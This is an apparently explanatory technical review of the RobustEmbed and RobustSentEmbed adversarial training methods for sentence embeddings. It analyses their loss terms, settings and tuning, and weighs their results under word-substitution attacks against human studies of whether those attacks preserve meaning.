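Both papers set $\rho$ to 0.5, which looks like an equal partnership. The step sizes make it very unequal, since $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$ and $\beta$ is $10^{-3}$. In five steps, the PGD part can move a coordinate by at most $5\times10^{-5}$, while the FGSM part can move it by $5\times10^{-3}$. So the PGD part can contribute about 1% of what the FGSM part can, and for most coordinates less, because only the steepest one gets a full step. (This assumes that the radius $\epsilon$ is large enough not to cut the FGSM part short. Neither paper gives its value.)

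If both parts start from the same random point, averaging them leaves that starting point unchanged. With these settings, $\delta_{\text{final}}$ is then roughly the random start plus half of the FGSM movement. Changing $\rho$ mostly scales the FGSM movement, and blending the two kinds of attack has little effect.

### The perturbed view as an extra positive

Once it has the perturbation, RobustEmbed encodes the perturbed sentence too. Let $z$, $z^+$ and $z^{\text{adv}}$ be the embeddings of the first dropout version, the second dropout version and the perturbed version. For a set of positives $P$ and negatives from the rest of the batch, the contrastive loss is

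$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(z,P)=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p)/\tau}+\sum_{\text{neg}}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\text{neg}})/\tau}}$$

and RobustEmbed minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(z,\{z^+,z^{\text{adv}}\}\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(z^{\text{adv}},\{z^+\}\big),\qquad\lambda_1=\tfrac{1}{128}$$

This loss has the same form as that of RoCL, the image method from 2020, but uses sentences instead of images. Rafiei Asl and colleagues call the second term, which matches the perturbed version directly to the clean positive, a regulariser.

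A weight of 1/128 makes the second term look like a minor correction. But, as in RoCL, one good partner is enough to keep the first term low. Take a temperature of 0.05, and suppose the clean positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the sentence and the perturbed version only 0.6. Their exponents are 18 and 12, so the perturbed version's share of the numerator is

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{18}+e^{12}}\approx0.0025$$

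or about 0.25%. Now add two negatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. The first term comes to about 0.00034. If the perturbation were far more damaging and pushed the similarity from 0.6 down to 0, the first term would rise by only a quarter of one percent. An encoder trained on this term alone could leave the perturbed sentence almost anywhere.

The second term, the regulariser, has no closely matched clean pair to keep it small. With a similarity of 0.6 between the perturbed version and the clean positive, and the same two negatives, it comes to about 0.13. Multiplied by 1/128, that is 0.0010, roughly three times the first term. The derivative of the weighted second term with respect to that similarity is about 1,100 times that of the first term, so in this example nearly all the gradient pulling the perturbed sentence towards the clean positive comes from the regulariser.

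Rafiei Asl and colleagues present RobustEmbed's objective as a min-max problem, in which the encoder minimises the highest value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(X+\delta,\{X^+\})$ that a perturbation can reach. The perturbation search raises this loss, which is then the second term of the training loss, with a weight of 1/128.

They tested four weights for the regulariser in 2023, and this is their only tuning table that includes an attack. The last row gives the average success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

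| Weight of the regularising term | 1/512 | 1/256 | 1/128 | 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 75.84 | 77.06 | 77.51 | 76.46 |
| Transfer tasks | 84.66 | 85.87 | 86.20 | 85.93 |
| TextFooler success rate (%) | 42.58 | 40.32 | 37.97 | 44.37 |

Reducing the regulariser's weight below 1/128 lets more attacks succeed, as expected from the arithmetic. The arithmetic does not explain why doubling the weight to 1/64 worsens every measure. The table has no run without the regulariser, so it does not show how much total protection the regulariser provides.

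### Perturbing each token separately

RobustSentEmbed adds a second perturbation, $\eta$, whose size varies across the tokens of a sentence. Rafiei Asl and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 method by Li and Qiu. Some words matter more to a sentence's meaning than others, and an attacker will target those words, so the training perturbation should be larger for them.

A scaling index compares each token's perturbation with the largest one in the sentence:

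$$n^i=\frac{\|\eta_i\|_P}{\max_j\|\eta_j\|_P}$$

The update then takes a normalised gradient step of size $\gamma$ for each token and multiplies the result by the index:

$$\eta_i\leftarrow n^i\Big(\eta_i+\gamma\,\frac{g_{\eta_i}}{\|g_{\eta_i}\|_P}\Big)$$

Another projection keeps $\eta$ within the radius $\epsilon$.

Suppose one token has a perturbation of length 0.004 and another has one of length 0.001, so their indices are 1 and 0.25. Suppose also that each step adds 0.001 in the direction the perturbation already points, then multiplies the result by the token's index. After one step the lengths are 0.005 and 0.0005. The second token's index is now 0.1, so after two steps the lengths are 0.006 and 0.00015. The ratio between them rises from 4 to 10 to 40, and within a few steps nearly all of the perturbation is on one token.

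Rafiei Asl and colleagues write that the index allows larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients. As printed, the formula does this only indirectly at best. It divides each token's gradient by that gradient's own length, so tokens take steps of the same size however large their gradients are. The index instead favors tokens whose perturbations are already large. Some of that size carries over from earlier in training, because the algorithm keeps a table of perturbations with a row for each word in the vocabulary. It starts each token from the perturbation stored for its word and saves the new value at the end of the search. A word whose gradients keep pointing the same way can therefore build up a large perturbation over many sentences.

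During the search, the gradients for both perturbations come from the sentence with both $\delta$ and $\eta$ added. After the search, the perturbed positive in the contrastive loss contains only $\delta_{\text{final}}$, and the word-spotting task uses $\eta$.

### Replaced-token detection

The word-spotting task comes from ELECTRA, a 2020 language model trained using two networks. A generator fills in the masked tokens in a sentence with plausible guesses, and a discriminator then labels every token of the result as original or replaced.

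If the original sentence is "The film opened on Friday", the generator receives "The [blank] opened on Friday" and might fill the blank with "shop". "The shop opened on Friday" is a plausible sentence, so a discriminator given only this text could not reliably identify the replacement. In RobustSentEmbed the discriminator also receives $h$, the embedding of the original sentence. If $h$ encodes that the sentence was about a film, the discriminator can use it to identify "shop" as a replacement.

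To make the task harder, the algorithm adds the token-level perturbation to the vectors $X''$ of the edited sentence, so that the discriminator works from $X^{\text{adv}}=X''+\eta$. With $D(X^{\text{adv}},h,j)$ as the probability that it assigns to token $j$ being original, the loss for a sentence is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}=\sum_{j}\Big[-\mathbb{1}(x''_j=x_j)\log D(X^{\text{adv}},h,j)-\mathbb{1}(x''_j\neq x_j)\log\big(1-D(X^{\text{adv}},h,j)\big)\Big]$$

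where $x_j$ and $x''_j$ are the tokens at position $j$ before and after the edit. (Rafiei Asl and colleagues print the condition as a comparison between $X_j$ and the perturbed vector $X_j^{\text{adv}}$. Those two would almost never be equal, and every token would count as replaced, so the comparison presumably concerns the tokens.)

The gradient of this loss flows through $h$ back into the encoder. Storing more detail about a sentence's words in the embedding helps the discriminator and lowers the loss. Rafiei Asl and colleagues expect this to make the embedding more resistant to token-level attacks.

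Replaced-token detection could also make the encoder less robust to synonym swaps. The contrastive terms train the encoder to ignore small changes, whereas replaced-token detection trains it to record which words were there. That is useful when a replacement changes the meaning, as when "shop" replaces "film". But if the generator fills in "movie", the discriminator should still label it a replacement, and an encoder that helps it do so has to keep "film" and "movie" apart. An attacker who swaps synonyms can exploit that distinction. The published comparisons don't isolate the two effects, so which is stronger remains an empirical question.

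Replaced-token detection does fill a gap, though, because it is the only part of RobustSentEmbed that trains the model to detect a one-word change. The contrastive part uses only ordinary in-batch negatives, whereas CLINE used sentences edited to change their meaning. Rafiei Asl and colleagues name harder negatives as future work in both papers.

### The total loss

Put together, RobustSentEmbed minimises

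$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(z,\{z^+,z^{\text{adv}}\}\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(z^{\text{adv}},\{z^+\}\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}$$

with $\lambda_1=1/128$ and $\lambda_2=0.005$. The first term is mostly ordinary SimCSE training, because the clean positive usually dominates it. The second pulls the perturbed sentence towards the clean positive and does most of the adversarial training. The third pushes the embedding to carry word-level detail.

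The detection term is also larger than its weight of 0.005 suggests, because its loss is summed over tokens. If the discriminator assigns a 95% probability to the right answer for every token in a 20-token sentence, the loss is still about 1.03, or 0.005 after weighting. In the example above, the weighted regulariser contributed 0.001 and the first term 0.0003. The size of a loss doesn't show how strongly it affects the encoder, and much of the detection loss trains the discriminator. Still, this third term need not be small late in training, when the contrastive terms are close to zero. Rafiei Asl and colleagues note that it makes convergence harder.

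The 2024 paper is inconsistent about where the perturbation is added. In the main text, it is added to the finished sentence vector, giving $z^{\text{adv}}=z+\delta_{\text{final}}$. In the algorithm at the end, it is added to the token embeddings, and the encoder then processes the result.

Perturbing the token vectors would train something very different from perturbing the sentence vector. A perturbation of the token vectors passes through all the encoder's layers, which may amplify or damp it, and training can teach the encoder to damp it. A perturbation of the sentence vector is added after the last layer, so the encoder cannot damp it. It would also be a weak challenge at these step sizes. Ignoring the random start, the mixed perturbation moves each of the 768 coordinates by at most about 0.0025, so its total length is at most 0.07. Even for a sentence vector of length one, the cosine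 similarity between the original and perturbed vectors would stay at about 0.998 or higher, and it would be higher still for a longer vector.

The algorithm's version is more likely. It matches the 2023 algorithm, and in both papers the perturbation search computes its gradient with respect to a change in $X$, which Rafiei Asl and colleagues define as the sub-word token embeddings. The training and attack commands in the README of the public RobustEmbed code don't show where the perturbation is applied.

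### Settings

| Setting | RobustEmbed (2023) | RobustSentEmbed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1 million Wikipedia sentences | 1 million Wikipedia sentences |
| Epochs (passes through the text) | 2 | 4 |
| Batch size | 64 or 128 | 64 or 128 |
| Steps of each kind | 5 | 5 |
| PGD step size $\alpha$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| FGSM step size $\beta$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Mixing factor $\rho$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
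| Norm | max-norm | max-norm |
| Weight of the regularising term $\lambda_1$ | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| Weight of replaced-token detection $\lambda_2$ | none | 0.005 |

The training sentences are the same million that Gao and colleagues used for SimCSE. Both encoders pass the vector of the marker token at the start of the input through one extra layer. Training takes two to four hours, which is short for adversarial training, because the encoder starts from a pretrained language model.

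Rafiei Asl and colleagues do not report the radius $\epsilon$, the spread of the random start, the token-level step size $\gamma$ or the temperature. The training command for the public RobustEmbed code sets the temperature to 0.05, the value assumed in the example above, and cuts sentences off at 32 tokens. It runs for one epoch and checks the encoder every 125 steps, whereas the 2023 paper has two epochs and a check every 250 steps. The command also starts four parallel processes with 64 sentences each, or 256 sentences per step, but in the papers Rafiei Asl and colleagues say they used small batches because they were short of graphics processors. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published encoder has to guess several of these settings.

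They also say that the method is designed for models like BERT, which turn text into numerical representations, and that it may not carry over to generative models like GPT.

### Scores on unaltered text

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for RoCL. RobustEmbed and RobustSentEmbed avoided this on the standard tests. The table gives results for BERT-base. The transfer column is the average accuracy of a logistic regression classifier on the frozen embeddings across six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

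| Encoder | STS average | Transfer average |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 76.06 | 85.71 |
| USCAL | 76.31 | 85.80 |
| RobustEmbed | 77.51 | 86.20 |
| RobustSentEmbed | 77.90 | 86.03 |

RobustSentEmbed scored highest on six of the seven similarity tests, while SimCSE scored 0.6 points higher on the 2013 test. Its largest gains over USCAL were 2.7 points on the 2014 test and 2.6 on the 2012 test. With RoBERTa-base, RobustSentEmbed's lead over USCAL on STS was smaller, 77.57 to 77.08.

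Part of the lead on STS depends on which USCAL score is used. Rafiei Asl and colleagues retrained the baselines and got 76.31 for USCAL with BERT-base, which gives a lead of 1.59 points. Miao and colleagues, who developed USCAL, had reported 77.29, which reduces the lead to 0.61. Scores for the same method can evidently differ by about a point between research groups, so a lead of one or two points on STS is modest evidence of an improvement. The lead of 0.23 points on the transfer tasks is weaker still. Rafiei Asl and colleagues repeated their attack experiments five times, but they report no repeated training runs or error ranges for the clean scores.

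The 2024 comparison also leaves out RobustEmbed, but the results in the two papers suggest that token-level perturbation and replaced-token detection added little. STS rose by 0.39 points, transfer accuracy fell by 0.17, and the average success rate of each of five attacks on classifiers fell by less than one point. RobustSentEmbed was also trained for twice as many epochs, so these differences can't be attributed to the new components alone.

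Wang and Isola's two measures, alignment and uniformity, are consistent with an encoder that became steadier without collapsing. RobustSentEmbed has an alignment of 0.051, compared with 0.073 for the other representation that Rafiei Asl and colleagues quote. For vectors of length one, these correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.97 and 0.96 between the members of a positive pair. Uniformity is almost the same, at −2.295 and −2.305, so the better alignment did not come from crowding the embeddings together. RobustEmbed's alignment is in between, at 0.058. Neither paper states which positive pairs were averaged. If they were dropout pairs, the improvement concerns random noise inside the network and is not direct evidence of robustness to edited text.

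### Choosing the settings

Rafiei Asl and colleagues based their settings on tables that give the average STS correlation for each value they tried. The results for the mixing factor are as follows.

| Mixing factor $\rho$ | RobustEmbed | RobustSentEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FGSM only) | 76.36 | 76.06 |
| 0.25 | 76.91 | 76.85 |
| 0.5 | 77.51 | 77.90 |
| 0.75 | 77.04 | 77.34 |
| 1 (PGD only) | 76.48 | 76.34 |

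Rafiei Asl and colleagues conclude that an even mixture generates more powerful perturbations. But given the step sizes, the PGD part barely moves, so going from 0 to 0.5 mainly halves the FGSM movement. The table may show only that the full movement was too large for good STS scores. A run with FGSM alone and a step size of $5\times10^{-4}$ would separate the two explanations. In the bottom row, no coordinate moves more than $5\times10^{-5}$ from its random start, and the scores are close to SimCSE's 76.06, as expected for an encoder trained with hardly any adversarial perturbation.

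The comparison of norms has a similar problem, because the same radius allows perturbations of different sizes under different norms. RobustSentEmbed scored 77.90 under the max-norm, 76.84 under the 2-norm and 76.52 under the 1-norm, and the order was the same for RobustEmbed. With 15,360 coordinates, a max-norm radius of $\epsilon$ lets every coordinate move by $\epsilon$ at once, while the same radius under the 2-norm lets each move by less than a hundredth of that if all move equally. Unless Rafiei Asl and colleagues adjusted the radius for each norm, they were partly comparing perturbation sizes.

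The 2023 grid of step sizes gives some idea of how noisy these scores are. RobustEmbed scored 73.8 when both step sizes were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, a setting that allows almost no adversarial movement. The PGD-only run in the table above also allows almost none, but it scored 76.48. The 2.7-point gap between these nearly identical treatments is larger than RobustEmbed's lead over SimCSE. Either the training runs vary a great deal or the experiments differed in some unreported way.

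The STS score rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 9 in the 2023 paper and from 1 to 12 in the 2024 paper, with negligible gains beyond that. Rafiei Asl and colleagues chose five steps to save running time.

It is also unclear whether the scores in these tables come from development or test data. Rafiei Asl and colleagues write that they compared settings on the development set of the STS tasks, which is the proper procedure because it keeps the test data for the final measurement. But RobustSentEmbed's best score in both the mixing table and the norm table is 77.90, exactly its average on the seven tests, and RobustEmbed's best score is 77.51, also exactly its test average. RobustSentEmbed's score of 76.06 with FGSM alone also matches SimCSE's test average, though that could be chance.

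Scores from different data would be unlikely to match to the second decimal in both papers, so the tables most likely contain at least some test scores. If those scores also guided the choice of settings, the published averages are somewhat too high, because they are the best of several attempts on the test data. RobustSentEmbed's score varies by 1.84 points across the five mixing factors alone, which is more than its 1.59-point lead over USCAL. SimCSE and USCAL may not have benefited from a similar search.

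RobustEmbed and RobustSentEmbed tuned almost every setting for similarity scores on unaltered text, whichever data they used, and kept the training checkpoint with the highest STS average. With batches of 64 and a check every 250 steps, two epochs give about 125 checkpoints to choose from. The only setting with published results under attack is the weight of the regularising term in the 2023 paper.

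Tuning on clean text matters because the best settings for clean text need not be the best for robustness. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) found that as the PGD step size grows from 0.01 to 0.05, it becomes hard for a BERT-base classifier of film reviews to reach the best accuracy both on clean text and under attack. That classifier learned from labels, and sentence embeddings may behave differently, but the 2023 grid for RobustEmbed shows a similar pattern on clean text. With FGSM steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, the STS score was 77.5 for the smallest PGD steps and 71.7 for the largest. Choosing the settings with the highest STS score therefore ruled out the larger steps, and Rafiei Asl and colleagues did not report how well an encoder trained with them would have resisted an attack.

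## Word-substitution attacks on RobustSentEmbed

Rafiei Asl and colleagues tuned RobustSentEmbed almost entirely on unaltered text, so the evidence for its robustness comes from its performance under attack. They compared SimCSE, USCAL and RobustSentEmbed, all built on BERT-base, and fine-tuned each encoder on seven tasks. Four involve classifying the sentiment of reviews (IMDb, MR and SST2 for films, Yelp for businesses), one involves deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and two are natural language inference (SNLI and MNLI). They then ran five automated text attacks on every fine-tuned model, with 1,000 attack samples per experiment, and repeated each experiment five times.

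### The five attacks

The attacks run in TextAttack, a Python library that implements many published attacks in a common form. All five follow the usual pattern of trying replacements for the most important words, and differ mainly in where the replacements come from and how they are limited. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the limits below for four of the attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Rafiei Asl and colleagues do not list the limits they used.

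- TextFooler takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each important word from a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The new word needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one, and the Universal Sentence Encoder has to rate the texts at least 0.878 similar.
- TextBugger finds important words from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. It makes five altered versions of each word, including misspellings, and keeps the most damaging one.
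- PWWS ranks words by combining their importance with the damage that their best replacement does. The replacements are WordNet synonyms, with no further limit on similarity.
- BAE replaces important words or inserts new ones beside them, using the 50 likeliest words according to a BERT model that predicts words from context. The sentence similarity must stay at 0.936 or above.
- BERTAttack looks for the words, or pieces of words, on which the prediction depends most, and takes 48 candidates for each from BERT. It may change up to 40% of the words, and its limit on sentence similarity is only 0.2.

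### Success rates on the seven tasks

| Average attack success rate (%) | SimCSE | USCAL | RobustSentEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.61 | 56.72 | 37.10 |
| TextBugger | 48.91 | 33.40 | 20.16 |
| PWWS | 60.71 | 46.77 | 28.33 |
| BAE | 70.15 | 53.77 | 34.27 |
| BERTAttack | 75.51 | 58.62 | 38.81 |

RobustSentEmbed had the lowest success rate in all 35 combinations of attack and task. (The SimCSE average for TextFooler seems to contain a slip, since the seven task scores average 73.32. The difference is too small to matter here.)

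Rafiei Asl and colleagues write that RobustSentEmbed reduces the attack success rate to less than half across all attacks. Compared with SimCSE, this is true for TextBugger, PWWS and BAE, but narrowly false for TextFooler and BERTAttack. Compared with USCAL, it is not true for any of the five averages or the 35 individual results, and the averages fall by 34% to 40%.

USCAL, an earlier and simpler method, is the more informative baseline because it also trains on perturbed token vectors. Depending on the attack, USCAL alone achieves 43% to 54% of the total reduction from SimCSE to RobustSentEmbed.

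Random variation in the choice of texts can't explain RobustSentEmbed's lead over USCAL. The smallest lead on any task is 9.9 points, while a success rate near 40% over 1,000 attempts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That standard error doesn't include variation between separately trained encoders. Rafiei Asl and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across the five repetitions, or whether they retrained anything between repetitions.

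They also omit the clean accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers, so readers can't calculate accuracy under attack. The transfer scores in their paper can't be used instead, because those come from logistic regression on frozen embeddings. A plot does show that attacks on RobustSentEmbed needed more queries and reduced accuracy less than attacks on USCAL.

The missing limits make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. When Hauser and colleagues ran BAE through TextAttack on an ordinary BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, it succeeded in 31.50% of cases, while Rafiei Asl and colleagues report 75.15% for SimCSE on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 80 words, which give an attack fewer words to change. But review length probably doesn't explain the gap, because their success rates for TextFooler, PWWS and BERTAttack were all higher than those for SimCSE. The two groups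 more likely ran BAE with different limits.

### Adversarial STS

Rafiei Asl and colleagues also introduced adversarial STS, a test that targets a model's similarity scores instead of class labels. It uses sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark and SICK-Relatedness. The attack edits a pair to push the model's predicted score as far as possible from the human score. If people rated a pair 4.6 out of 5 and the model predicts 4.4, the attack searches for substitutions that lower the prediction, for example to 3. For a pair with a low rating, it tries to raise the prediction.

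BERTAttack succeeded in 32.23% of cases against SimCSE, 27.26% against USCAL and 12.80% against RobustSentEmbed. The other four attacks succeeded in 23% to 28% of cases against SimCSE and 8% to 13% against RobustSentEmbed. These results are better, in relative terms, than those for classification. TextFooler, BAE and BERTAttack succeeded less than half as often against RobustSentEmbed as against USCAL.

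Rafiei Asl and colleagues write in their introduction that attack success on adversarial STS fell from 71.86% to 12.80%. The starting figure does not match their results table, where the corresponding number for SimCSE is 32.23% and no entry is higher than 32.85%. The reduction is therefore about 60%, which is still large but less than the 82% the introduction implies.

The paper also gives no threshold for a successful attack, which the test needs because a predicted similarity can be wrong by any amount. In the example above, an edit that lowers the prediction from 4.4 to 3 succeeds if the threshold is one point and fails if it is two.

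A more basic difficulty is that people rated the similarity of the original pair, not the altered one. Suppose an attack changes "guitar" to "drums" in one of two sentences about a man playing the guitar. The sentences are now less similar, so a model's predicted similarity should fall. Adversarial STS would still count the lower prediction as an error, and an encoder whose prediction stayed the same would score better.

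### Testing the encoder and the classifier together

In the classification tests, the attacks target a fine-tuned model, whose weights have changed since the contrastive training. An attack succeeds when it flips the label, which depends on how far and in what direction the vector moves, and on how close the text was to the boundary between classes. The success rates therefore don't measure how far a substitution moves a frozen embedding, which matters for a search engine or duplicate finder that compares the vectors directly. Adversarial STS comes closer to measuring this, but Rafiei Asl and colleagues describe its output as a regression score, so it may also involve a fitted output layer.

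None of the five attacks was designed specifically for RobustSentEmbed. This matters because a defence can lower an attack's success rate by disrupting its search while the model itself stays fragile. Li and colleagues found this with SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. TextFooler succeeded in 66.1% of cases when SAFER averaged the copies' scores, but in only 17.6% when it took a vote on their labels, although the underlying model was the same. TextFooler uses small changes in the scores to find substitutions that help, and voting hides most of those changes. RobustSentEmbed doesn't use voting, but training that makes a model respond less to small changes in its input could also weaken the signal TextFooler uses.

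A more thorough search can also find errors that TextFooler misses. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, kept TextFooler's limits but replaced its word-by-word search with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines many versions of a text. The attack's success rate against an ordinary BERT classifier rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, while the number of queries per text rose from 77 to about 3,226. The stronger search might raise the success rate more against a defended model, since TextFooler's search fails on more of that model's texts.

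### Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune an encoder anyway could apply adversarial training at that stage, using the labels. Rafiei Asl and colleagues did not compare RobustSentEmbed with any such method, and Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark of fine-tuning defences predates RobustSentEmbed. Both groups attacked classifiers of IMDb reviews, so readers can at least compare their results. FreeLB++ is the variant of FreeLB that searches a larger region around each text.

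| Attack success rate on IMDb (%) | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERTAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: ordinary BERT | 88.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Li and colleagues: FreeLB | 68.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Li and colleagues: FreeLB++ | 51.0 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues: SimCSE | 75.3 | 52.2 | 78.4 |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues: RobustSentEmbed | 40.0 | 23.2 | 41.5 |

Compared with its own undefended baseline, FreeLB lowers the success rate by 18% to 23%, FreeLB++ by 39% to 43%, and RobustSentEmbed by 47% to 56%. These percentages don't rank the methods, because the two groups evidently ran quite different tests under the name TextBugger, which succeeded in 94.3% of cases against one baseline and 52.2% against the other. The figures do suggest that RobustSentEmbed's gains are plausible in size, since they are close to those of a strong defence that works in a similar way.

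The size of the perturbations may explain part of the similarity. Li and colleagues trained news classifiers with PGD and measured the radius as the length of the perturbation across all tokens. TextFooler succeeded in 77.0% of cases with a radius of 0.01 and in 54.3% with a radius of 0.1. By the same measure, RobustSentEmbed's step sizes allow a perturbation of about 0.3 for a 20-token sentence, ignoring the random start and assuming that its unreported radius doesn't limit the perturbation further. That is well above the smallest radius, which gave little protection.

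RobustSentEmbed has a practical advantage over FreeLB, which must repeat its adversarial training for every new task. Rafiei Asl and colleagues trained their encoder once and describe no adversarial step in the fine-tuning, so the protection apparently survived ordinary fine-tuning on seven tasks. They did not test whether adding FreeLB during fine-tuning would help further.

Adding attacked texts to the training data does not help consistently across tasks. Li and colleagues found that it helped against TextFooler on news. In the experiments of Hauser and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 84.99% to 56.20% on news but rose from 90.47% to 95.12% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues found no significant change on MR.

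Hauser and colleagues had more success with a method that needed less computation and replaced up to 40% of the words in each training text with random neighbours. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate fell to 29.79%. However, they drew the neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and knowing the attacker's vocabulary helps a defender a lot. When Li and colleagues gave three other defences the attacker's synonym list, TextFooler's success rate dropped by a further 12 to 16 points. RobustSentEmbed uses no synonym list, so its scores don't benefit from this advantage.

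### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Treating these numbers as measures of robustness assumes that a successful attack exposes a mistake. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler and claimed that its edits preserve meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. Several later studies contradict this claim. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic measures with human judgements and found that attacks often produce unnatural language and do not properly preserve the original label.

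Morris and colleagues criticised earlier studies for asking people whether the original and altered texts were "similar". They argued that people will call two long texts similar if only a few words differ, even when those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28. In one film review it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". In half of TextFooler's texts, an automatic grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before.

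They then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but under stricter limits. The similarity must be at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the sentences, and the grammar checker must find no new errors. Judges now gave average ratings between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. The attack also became far less effective. All five tasks used to test it also appear in the RobustSentEmbed experiments.

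| Attack success rate (%) | TextFooler on ordinary BERT | TFAdjusted on ordinary BERT | TextFooler on RobustSentEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0 | 13.9 | 40.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 43.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 31.4 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 37.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 34.2 |

Stricter limits on the attack protected an undefended model much more than RobustSentEmbed's training protected its encoder under the usual limits. Even one implementation detail can have an effect this large. Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift away in small steps that each pass the check. When they made it compare with the original, its success rate against ordinary BERT fell from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp and from 84.99% to 24.95% on news.

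Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, each inside a short window of surrounding text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the share was lower for the other attacks.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution in a text is acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack changes $i$ words, then

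$$p(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,q^{\,i}$$

With $q=0.24$, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. Averaging over the actual numbers of words changed gives a validity rate of about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks, slightly less for PWWS's, under 2% for BERTAttack's and around 1% for BAE's.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates how many attacks are valid, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But acceptable substitutions may also cluster in the same texts, because some texts consist of words with good synonyms and others don't. The formula would then underestimate the number of valid attacks. Even if all the acceptable substitutions were concentrated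 in a few texts, though, no more than about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of candidates. "Recommend" can mean to speak well of something or to push for it, and WordNet has different synonyms for each sense. PWWS doesn't distinguish between the senses, so it may change "recommend" to "urge" in a film review. When PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news texts, 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. The other sources of candidates were worse. In the kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, an average of only 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms in the right sense.

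This analysis used no human judges. A program chose the sense of each original word, and its mistakes could make good synonyms count as mismatches. WordNet also leaves out many words that would be acceptable in context. The percentages therefore make the replacements look worse than they are, though most are probably still mismatches.

Chiang and Lee also showed why the similarity check lets so many bad edits through. They replaced words in news texts with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered it by about as much as synonyms did. Replacing up to ten words with random common words still left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, close to the thresholds of around 0.85 that many attacks use. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly. The attacks thus rely on encoders whose similarity scores change little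 when the meaning changes, and then count it as a failure when the attacked model changes its prediction in response to the new meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest of these human studies in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They used TextAttack to run nine attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. They then asked 378 people whether the texts were positive or negative and whether a computer had altered them. The table gives their results for the four attacks that Rafiei Asl and colleagues also used, next to the ratings from Hauser and colleagues.

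| | Substitutions rated above 5 of 7 for keeping the meaning (%) | Texts given the original label (%) | Texts suspected of alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| PWWS | 13 | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERTAttack | 7 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 3 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Unaltered text | – | 88.8 | 21.4 |

People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as reliably as unaltered ones, but their labels for BAE's texts were little better than random guesses. The texts had at most 50 words, so results might differ for longer ones.

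The first two columns measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably negative. A sentiment classifier only has to get the label right, so most of TextFooler's successes do expose errors. A sentence embedding is supposed to represent the whole meaning, so adversarial STS should use the stricter standard of preserving meaning, which few of the edits meet.

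### What a comparison under the same attacks can show

One reply to these objections is that Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran the same attacks on all three encoders, so flawed edits affect all three sets of results. Suppose that half of BAE's successful texts are invalid whichever encoder it attacks. The valid success rates would then be about 35% for SimCSE and 17% for RobustSentEmbed, and their ratio would not change.

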